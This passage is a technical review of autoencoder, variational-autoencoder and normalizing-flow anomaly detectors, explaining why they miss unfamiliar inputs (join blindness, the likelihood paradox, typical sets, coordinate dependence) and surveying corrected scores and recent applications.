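| $(1.5,1.5)$ | $(2.37,2.37)$ | 1.5 |
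| $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| $(100,100)$ | $(3.11,3.11)$ | about 18,800 |

This network would detect the fire, but it copies $(0,0)$ perfectly, although the room is never at that temperature.

A false match of this kind is hard to avoid with a single middle unit. Suppose the codes of the two clusters are $-1$ and $1$. Decoding a code $t$ between them and encoding the result gives a new code $f(t)$. If the network pulls points near each cluster towards that cluster, then $f(t) < t$ for $t$ just above $-1$ and $f(t) > t$ for $t$ just below $1$. The encoder and decoder are continuous, so $f(t) = t$ somewhere in between, and the network exactly reproduces the decoded output of that code when given it as an input. If the network doesn't pull points towards the clusters, the problem may be worse, because it may reproduce every point along the path between them. A Boolean autoencoder avoids the problem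 because its middle unit has only two possible values, so there are no codes in between to decode.

With more middle units the decoder's outputs still form one connected sheet, so the sheet has to cross the gap between the clusters somewhere.

### A search for misleading digits

To see whether these failures occur with images, Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on images of some of the ten handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The middle layer had only two units, so Bouman and Heskes could inspect the whole range of codes on a grid. They decoded each code into an image, gave that image to the autoencoder as a new input, and measured its reconstruction error. They then looked for codes with a low error that were far from the codes of the training images.

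In a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, such an area lay at the edge of the code space. An image decoded from it shared some features with the three digits but did not resemble any of them. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a very small area of this kind lay between the codes for the two digits, and the image decoded from it looked like a mixture of a 0 and a 1.

| Normal digits | Error of the constructed image | Lowest error of any normal image |
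|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The errors are described as mean squared errors, but with pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error cannot exceed 1. They are more likely sums of squared errors over the 784 pixels of an image. An error of 8.47 would then mean that a typical pixel is off by about 0.1.

Part of the gap in error comes from how the two images were constructed. A decoded image lies exactly on the surface of possible outputs, whereas a real digit has irregularities that two numbers cannot record. An image decoded from the code of an ordinary 4 might also have a much lower error than any real 4. Still, both constructed images have lower errors than every normal image, so any threshold that accepts even one normal image would accept them too.

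Bouman and Heskes did not find these failures in every case, and how easy they were to find depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Not every such region was a fault. In the network trained on 0 and 1, an area with few training images corresponded to a 1 drawn at a steep slant, which most people would accept as a 1. The paper's title calls autoencoders unreliable, but in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025), Bouman makes the weaker claim that there are "no guarantees" that the usual assumptions hold in practice. The experiments support this weaker claim, since they show that failures exist but not how common they are.

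They recommend that developers search their own networks in the same way. With two middle units and 100 values for each, the grid has 10,000 images. With 16 middle units it would have $10^{32}$, so they suggest following the slope of the error instead. Such a search can prove that a network has a blind spot, but the network may still have one if the search finds nothing.

### Failures that nobody searched for

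An attacker who wants to get past a monitor can do the same search. Without an attacker, an unfamiliar input is reconstructed well only if it happens to lie near the sheet. Random noise practically never does, because a thin sheet takes up almost none of a space with hundreds of dimensions. But most real faults are not random noise, and they can share structure with the training data. A fire changes both thermometer readings together, as ordinary weather does, and an unfamiliar letter consists of pen strokes, as a digit does.

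Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, give examples using pictures that were not designed to fool the network. Their autoencoder, trained only on handwritten digits, also reproduced plain black images, fragments of digits, and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. It did not reproduce a picture of a shirt. Yoon, Noh and Park chose these pictures as illustrations, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

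The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large experiments at CERN, tested an autoencoder for finding jets, or sprays of particles, in which some of the particles are invisible dark matter (*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, 2025). The researchers described each jet with eight numbers. They trained the autoencoder on simulated jets from events with top quarks, which known physics explains, and tested it on simulated jets with dark matter. When the error on the top-quark jets was at its lowest, the AUROC was close to 0.5, so the detector did about as well as guessing. Reducing the middle layer from six units to five, four, three or two gave similar results.

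Earlier studies had distinguished dark-matter jets from light-quark jets with autoencoders. Top-quark jets are more varied and more like dark-matter jets, and the collaboration concluded that an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce top-quark jets also reproduces dark-matter jets. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back towards 0.5 while the network's reconstructions kept improving. Stopping training at the right moment would have given a better detector, but choosing that moment requires examples of the unfamiliar jets, which a physicist looking for unknown particles doesn't have.

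### Between the normal groups, or only what they share

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain both missed detections and false alarms by the set of outputs that a network can produce. They suppose that the normal data consist of several groups, each lying, at least locally, in its own flat space, and they compare three sets. The union contains the points that belong to at least one of these spaces. The join is the span of all the groups, including every mixture of them. The meet contains only the directions that all the groups share. The meet lies inside the union, which lies inside the join, so an input's distance to the join is at most its distance to the union, which is at most its distance to the meet.

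Consider a machine with four sensors and two modes of operation. The first sensor varies in both modes, the second only in mode A, the third only in mode B, and the fourth never. The squared distances for three inputs are:

| Input | To the join | To the union | To the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,3,0,0)$, normal in mode A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $(2,3,3,0)$, both modes at once | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| $(2,0,0,3)$, fourth sensor moves | 9 | 9 | 9 |

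If a network outputs the nearest point it can produce, these distances are its reconstruction errors. A network whose outputs fill the join reconstructs the mixture of the two modes with zero error, a failure that Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. A network that can produce only the meet rejects normal inputs. Only the union separates the normal input from both faults. No linear autoencoder can learn the union, because the outputs of a linear network form a flat space. If they include $(0,3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3,0)$, they must include the sum $(0,3,3,0)$.

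One test of this used artificial data made of two groups. A linear autoencoder with two middle units reconstructed normal and unfamiliar points with almost the same average error, and its AUROC was 0.46. A ReLU network, also with two middle units, learned something close to the union of the two groups and reached an AUROC of 1.00. A linear network with one middle unit reconstructed both kinds of points badly, and its AUROC was 0.42.

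Baldi and Hornik's theorem explains why a middle layer that is too narrow tends to keep the directions that the modes share. Suppose the first sensor has a variance of 4 in both modes, the second varies only in mode A, with a variance of 6, and the third varies only in mode B, also with a variance of 6. If each mode supplies half the training data, the second and third sensors each have a variance of only 3 over the whole dataset. A linear autoencoder with one middle unit therefore keeps the first sensor, although another sensor varies more in each mode. With ten equally common modes, each mode's own sensor would have an overall variance of only 0.6.

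Yamaç and colleagues attribute both failures described by Bouman and Heskes, the copies far from the data and the false matches between clusters, to an overly broad range of outputs. In the version with flat spaces, however, this explains only mixtures. The input $(2,100,0,0)$ lies in the space of mode A, so even a network that had learned the union perfectly would reproduce it. Excluding it requires a limit on how far each group extends.

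To test the account on images, they used the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal again and the other seven as unfamiliar. As part of a remedy, they placed a second autoencoder inside the first, trained on its codes. This gives two scores: the usual error between the input image and the final output, and the change that the inner autoencoder makes to the code. They set the thresholds so that about 5 percent of normal images exceeded at least one of them. The shares of unfamiliar images above each threshold, averaged over twelve runs, were:

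| Unfamiliar digit | Image error | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% |

In this interpretation, an 8 lies mostly outside the join of 4, 5 and 7. The outer autoencoder cannot reproduce it, so the image error is large. What remains in the code looks like a 5, so the inner autoencoder changes the code little. A 1 lies inside the join but outside the union. The outer encoder therefore retains it, and the image error is usually small, but the inner autoencoder changes its code, and the output often looks like a 7.

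The digit 9 fits neither pattern, since 87 percent of the nines passed both checks. They probably passed because a 9 differs from some handwritten fours or sevens by only a short stroke, so it lies close to the union itself. If so, a network could learn the normal groups very well and still fail to detect nines.

These are ordinary digits written by people, and nobody searched for them. Results for plain autoencoders with nine middle units also suggest that the digit 1 is a frequent cause of missed detections:

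| Normal digits | Unfamiliar digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 7 | 0.70 |
| 2, 3, 6, 9 | 0, 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.83 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 | 0.89 |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 9 | 0.91 |

The AUROC is lowest when the digit 1 is one of only three unfamiliar digits, and highest when 1 is a normal digit. Four sets of digits are too few to exclude other explanations. But a monitor could have an AUROC of 0.89 for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and still miss nearly all examples of one or two digits.

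### The copying shortcut

A rival explanation is that autoencoders miss anomalies because they learn to copy whatever they receive. In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), You, Cui and colleagues trained each network on photographs of fifteen kinds of defect-free industrial products and materials. The networks reconstructed features that a separate, pretrained network had extracted from the photographs. For three different designs, detection improved at first and then became much worse, while the training error kept shrinking. Images rendered from the reconstructed features still showed the defects.

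You et al. attributed this to an "identical shortcut". They illustrated it with a single layer that computes $y = xw + b$, where $w$ is a square matrix. Training can reduce the error to zero by turning $w$ into the identity matrix and $b$ into zero, but the layer then copies normal and defective inputs alike. They argued that training is more likely to find this shortcut as the normal data become more varied, because copying is much easier than learning what all the products look like. In support, they found that detection kept improving as the error fell when each product had its own fully connected network. By 2024, He, Jiang et al. were calling such shortcuts a "well-known challenge" (*Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection*).

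Cai, Chen and Cheng objected in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) that this explanation ignores the bottleneck. If linear layers compress $D$ numbers into $d$ and expand them again, they can copy every input only if the product of their two weight matrices is the $D \times D$ identity matrix. This gives $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ unknown weights, from which Cai et al. concluded that copying is impossible when $d < D/2$. The conclusion is correct, but counting equations is not enough to prove it. Copying is in fact impossible for any $d < D$, because the product has rank at most $d$, as in Baldi and Hornik's theorem, while the identity matrix has rank $D$.

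The two groups analysed different networks. The layer in You and colleagues' argument has no bottleneck and can copy everything, which an autoencoder with a bottleneck cannot do. Yoon and colleagues' network could not copy everything either, since it failed to reconstruct the shirt. But a network can miss an anomaly even if it cannot copy everything. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders with narrow middle layers still reproduce some abnormal regions, and they attribute this to the networks' ability to generalise.

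The fall in detection during training isn't proof of a copying shortcut either. The CMS Collaboration saw the same rise and fall in detection, and its detector did no better with only two middle units for eight inputs, which are too few to copy every possible input. Bouman and Heskes chose two middle units for their digit networks partly to rule out this explanation. A network's outputs can spread from the normal data into neighbouring regions long before they cover the whole input space, which is enough to explain the missed detections.

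Cai and colleagues' own remedy is to make the code carry no more information than normal images need, so that no capacity is left for a tumour or an infection. They tested it by varying the number of middle units on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans. The AUROC was:

| Middle units | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
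|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Four units worked best for both sets of X-rays, compared with 32 and 16 for the brain scans, which vary more from one healthy person to another. Even at the best width, the X-ray detectors missed a lot. Cai and colleagues found the best widths by looking at the test results, a practice they call undesirable.

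A narrow code limits how much information reaches the output, but reconstructing an unfamiliar input may take no more information than reconstructing a normal one. The linear autoencoder for the thermometers has a single middle unit, the fewest possible, and the one number it carries is enough to reproduce $(100,100)$.

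## Variational autoencoders and probability as the measure of familiarity

A linear autoencoder reproduces $(100,100)$ because its weights do not record how far the training data extend along the principal subspace. A model that estimated the probability of each input would assign an extremely low probability to readings of $(100,100)$ from a room whose temperature varies by a few degrees. In 2013, Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, which estimates such probabilities.

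### A code drawn from a distribution

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs two numbers for each middle unit, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The network then draws the code at random,

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns this code into a probability distribution over inputs, often a Gaussian centred on an output $g(z)$ with some variance $s^2$. The model also has a prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution of codes that does not depend on any input, usually a standard Gaussian for each unit. Drawing a code from the prior and decoding it produces a new artificial input, so the variational autoencoder is a generative model.

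The likelihood $p(x)$ is the probability density that the model gives to the input $x$. It is an average over all possible codes, which is usually too expensive to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{divergence}} .$$

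Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for $x$. With a Gaussian decoder, the reconstruction term is $-\lVert x-g(z)\rVert^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant, averaged over the drawn codes, so maximising it lowers the usual squared error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the input's code distribution differs from the prior. For Gaussians it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

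If every input had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every unit, the divergence would be zero, but the code would carry no information about the input. Training has to balance the two terms.

The two thermometers show what this changes. Let the decoder output $(2z,2z)$ with a variance of 1 around each reading. Since $z$ has a variance of 1, the artificial readings have variance $4+1=5$ and covariance 4, exactly as in the training data. The best encoder for this decoder has $\mu = 2(x_1+x_2)/9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/9$, and with it the bound equals $\log p(x)$. The novelty score is $-\log p(x)$, in natural logarithms:

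| Input | Reconstruction part | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$, in the training set | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| $(1,-1)$, in the training set | 3.3 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| $(3,-3)$, new | 11.3 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| $(100,100)$, new | 125.7 | 988.3 | 1,114.0 |

The monitor would now report the fire, mostly because the fire's code, 44.4, is far from the values that are likely under the prior. The points $(3,3)$ and $(1,-1)$ also count as equally ordinary, because the score accounts for how much the data vary in each direction.

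An and Cho used the variational autoencoder to detect anomalies in 2015. For each input, they drew several codes, decoded each one into a mean and a variance for every number in the input, and averaged the probability of the actual input under these distributions. They classed inputs with a low average as anomalies. This "reconstruction probability" corresponds to the first term of the bound and omits the divergence. It improves on plain reconstruction error because the decoder also predicts variances, so the same error counts for more on a steady sensor than on a noisy one. Later detectors often used the whole bound, or models that compute the likelihood exactly.

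### House numbers that seemed more familiar than the training data

Bishop proposed in 1994 that a network should refuse inputs with a low density under a model of its training data, and for more than twenty years this seemed the principled approach. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested it on three kinds of generative model: a variational autoencoder, PixelCNN and Glow. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from those before it. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into the same number of values with a simple distribution, so the image's likelihood can be computed exactly.

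They trained Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). They also trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

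| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | new FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | new CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. The variational autoencoder and PixelCNN also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

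Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

Such a model is far worse than guessing as a detector. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.936, but a developer without examples of the unfamiliar images can't know when to reverse it.

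### Blurred images reconstructed better than sharp ones

Reconstruction error from a variational autoencoder can rank images the wrong way round too. In September 2026 Yamaç and colleagues compared 200 clean video frames with versions that had increasing amounts of motion blur. They used the pretrained variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and measured how closely its output matched its input by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

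$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

for brightness between 0 and 1. The unit is the decibel (dB), and 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error.

| Blur | PSNR (dB) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.59 | – |
| 0.2 | 29.11 | 0.355 |
| 0.4 | 30.84 | 0.217 |
| 0.6 | 32.85 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 35.22 | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 37.01 | 0.035 |

At the strongest blur, the reconstruction of a typical pixel was off by about 1.4 percent of the brightness range, compared with 4.2 percent for a clean frame. Blurrier pictures therefore looked more familiar by this measure. The same network detected added noise with an AUROC of 0.998. Blur lowers the error because it removes fine detail that the code would have lost anyway, whereas noise adds fine detail that the code cannot hold.

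Yamaç and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way a variational autoencoder constrains its codes. Their plain autoencoder reproduced clean and strongly blurred images almost equally well, at 63.04 and 62.72 dB. But its code was three quarters the size of the image, while Stable Diffusion's is about one forty-eighth, so the smaller code may explain much of the difference. They also did not train the Stable Diffusion network on their clean images, so blurred images may have been within its training distribution.

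### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and his colleagues traced their result to a basic statistic. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, by about 18 percent in total variance. For a distribution $Q$ with the same mean as the training distribution $P$, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood as

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big],$$

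where $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean. For a density that peaks there, less variance means a higher likelihood. They proved that for a simplified Glow the approximation favours house numbers whatever the weights are. As it predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

The effect is much stronger in high dimensions. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a variance of 0.8 in every direction. Their average log-likelihood is $0.1d$ higher than that of familiar inputs, whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. With 10 dimensions, the difference is less than half a standard deviation. With 3,072 dimensions, it is nearly eight, so almost every unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than almost every familiar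 one.

Variance is only one form of simplicity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the unexpectedly high likelihoods go particularly to data simpler than the training set. An identity makes the reason precise:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence is a penalty for being unlike the model, but the entropy $H(Q)$, which measures how varied the data are, also matters. If $Q$ is simple enough, its low entropy outweighs the penalty. An ideal code based on the model would use $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits for $x$ (at some fixed precision). A model trained on photographs learns much that is true of all images, such as that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a code based on it also uses few bits for a plain picture of a house number.

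### The shell where the data lie

The region of highest density may contain almost no data. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but a random draw typically lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from it. More than 95 percent of draws lie between 54 and 57 from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion lies within 50. The log-density at the centre is $3072/2 = 1536$ higher than at distance 55.4, so the density is $e^{1536}$ times as high. Most draws still fall near 55.4 because the much greater volume at that distance more than makes up for the lower density.

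The draws concentrate in a thin shell. This shell is an example of a typical set, which is the information theorists' term for the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same group proposed that house numbers lie outside the typical set of a CIFAR-10 model, in a region of high density from which the model almost never draws. They noted in support that the model's samples never look like house numbers.

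The remedy is to raise an alarm if the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. Their test averages $-\log p(x)$ over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average over the training set. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar images. The shares of unfamiliar batches detected, with false alarms on at most 5 percent of familiar batches, include:

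| Model and training set | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testing inputs in batches is better for detecting a lasting change, such as a dirty lens, than a single strange frame. For PixelCNN, the likelihoods of images of letters and clothes overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. The same happened with Glow trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

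A rival explanation is that the models fit the data badly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this in one dimension by fitting a single Gaussian to data it cannot represent. If the data lie close to $-1$ and $1$, for example, the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also blame poor estimation and question the typical-set account. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good detection with a generalised typicality test, and concludes that the failures do not by themselves prove a bad fit.

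The two sides partly disagree about what a perfect model would do. If an image of a house number could never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give it a density of zero, so any high density must be an estimation error. If it could occur, even rarely, a perfect model might still give it a high density.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh went further and argued that a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are anomalies (*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, 2020). Re-encoding an input by an invertible function $f$ loses no information, so it should not change whether the input is an anomaly. But it does change the density:

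$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\Big|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big|^{-1}.$$

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. The probability density over side length is 1 for every tile. The density over area is 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9 metres. A detector that treats low density as unusual would rate these two tiles the same if it used side length, but would rate the larger one as more unusual if it used area.

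Le Lan and Dinh proved that for practically any score one might assign to inputs, some invertible re-encoding makes the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even leave the overall distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of any chosen normal input and any chosen anomaly. This matters for models such as Glow, which convert images into codes that follow a standard Gaussian, because the distribution of the codes does not determine which images get high densities.

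They also built an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but a density threshold would pick out only the dark grey ones. This is because the black pixels are spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times as large as the volume the white pixels occupy, so black and white have the same density.

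One objection is that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but reply that cameras and image processing also transform the data, and that pixel values were never designed to make density match human judgement. A second objection comes from the work of Zhang and her colleagues, who assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Under this assumption, a perfect model would detect every unfamiliar input, because an input with zero density in one set of coordinates has zero density in all of them. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible, and that anomalies need not be impossible under the training distribution. Their theorem shows that the success of density-based detection depends on the coordinates, so developers have to justify the ones they use, but it does not show that density fails in ordinary coordinates.

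*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example that involves no re-encoding. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean fits the familiar inputs perfectly and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred at $-10$ fits them badly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because its density falls steadily in the direction of the unfamiliar inputs.

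### Corrected scores

The best possible score is the ratio of an input's density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it does not change this ratio. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. Several corrections replace this assumption with a better one.

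Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio in 2019. They trained a second model on randomly altered training data, so that it learned general background statistics but less about the objects. The score is $\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p(x)$. Simple images get a high likelihood from both models, so subtracting one from the other largely removes their advantage. They reported better detection with PixelCNN, but the method requires choosing the alterations, and that choice is an implicit guess about the unfamiliar inputs.

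Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, as the background model. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's own code length:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per value with the model and 6.0 with the compressor, and an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 4.2. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives scores of $-2.5$ and $-1.8$, so the house number now looks less familiar. Simpler images tend to have higher likelihoods, which supports the complexity explanation. The correction should help least when familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex.

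Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced in 2020, is specific to variational autoencoders. For each new input, it retrains the encoder on that input alone and measures how much the bound improves. The encoder should already be nearly optimal for familiar inputs, so a large improvement suggests an unfamiliar one. A simple image's high likelihood does not make it look familiar, because the score measures only the change. The method needs a separate optimisation for every input, which is a serious drawback for a monitor that has to check 30 frames a second.

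Hierarchical models have several layers of codes, from fine detail up to overall content. In 2021 Havtorn and colleagues compared the usual likelihood bound of a hierarchical variational autoencoder with one that relies on the upper codes and lets the model fill in the lower ones. The two bounds differ a lot when the upper codes describe an input badly, even if the lower codes could reproduce its texture. Kim and colleagues also report that a hierarchical approach to normalizing flows improves detection.

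Some proposals use several models. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a generative network is no more trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs than a classifier, and recommends accounting for uncertainty about the network's weights. This differs from averaging five likelihoods, as Nalisnick and his colleagues did, because the models' likelihoods for an input can differ even when their average is high. Another score, WAIC, combines the average with a measure of how much the likelihoods differ. It had reportedly done well on the same image pairs, but Nalisnick and his colleagues could not reproduce the results.

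None of these corrections has fully solved the problem. The 2025 critique found that a modern generative model, the Diffusion Transformer, can still "fail catastrophically" as a detector. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that ratios, complexity corrections and likelihood regret all reduce a model to one or a few numbers, and instead compares likelihoods from many parts of a model.

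Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds noise to the inputs without changing the flow. The less an input resembles a stored collection of familiar examples, the more noise it receives, which lowers its likelihood. This still works if the flow receives meaningless noise in place of the image. The comparison with stored examples must therefore be detecting the unfamiliar inputs, with the flow only converting the result into a likelihood.

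### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications often keep the variational autoencoder but do not rely on its likelihood. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained one on pictures of people and trains from a camera on a German commuter train. They tested whether it could detect 5,001 pictures that an automatic system had wrongly cut out as objects. The score combined the code's distance from a learned prototype of each class with a reconstruction error that compares features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Its AUROC of 0.888 was among the best of the methods tested.

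On ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, the method's AUROC was 0.696 for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.801 for very different ones. A detector based on the nearest training examples reached 0.808 and 0.980. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the good railway result to the limited variety of the pictures, which show trains and people from the same angles.

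*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder to find small targets among radar echoes from the sea, so the unfamiliar inputs are the ones the operator wants to find. The researchers trained the network on echoes without targets and scored new echoes by their reconstruction error, which they preferred partly because likelihoods are hard to calibrate in high dimensions. On simulated and real data, the network detected more targets than classical methods at the same false-alarm rate. The gain was largest when they first rescaled each echo by the covariance of its neighbours, which evens out the natural variation of the sea.

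Likelihood itself does better on tables of measurements than on images. Kim and colleagues tested a normalizing flow on 47 such tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the runner-up's was 0.836. They attribute this result to the tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images, which agrees with the Gaussian calculation above. They found no reversal like the one with house numbers, though they count a reversal only if most other methods do clearly better. On one dataset the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but so was the AUROC of most other methods. They chose every method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that a developer may not have.

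## Methods that try to prevent missed detections, and how they compare

Ordinary training never penalises an autoencoder for reproducing an unfamiliar input, because it uses only familiar ones. Several groups have therefore changed the training to raise the error on inputs far from the data. Others have the monitor check the code as well as the error, or limit the codes that the decoder can receive. A denoising autoencoder is instead trained to repair damaged inputs, which changes what its error measures.

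### Raising the error away from the data

Yoon and colleagues turned the autoencoder into a probability model, which they call a normalized autoencoder. An input $x$ with reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ gets the density

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx .$$

The temperature $T$ sets how fast the density falls as the error grows, and $\Omega$ makes the total probability 1. The model can therefore give familiar inputs more probability only by giving other inputs less. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data, and the slope of this average with respect to the weights is

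$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla \ell(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{model}}\big[\nabla \ell(x')\big]\Big).$$

Each training step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on samples from the model's own distribution. When that distribution matches the training distribution, the two effects cancel and training stops.

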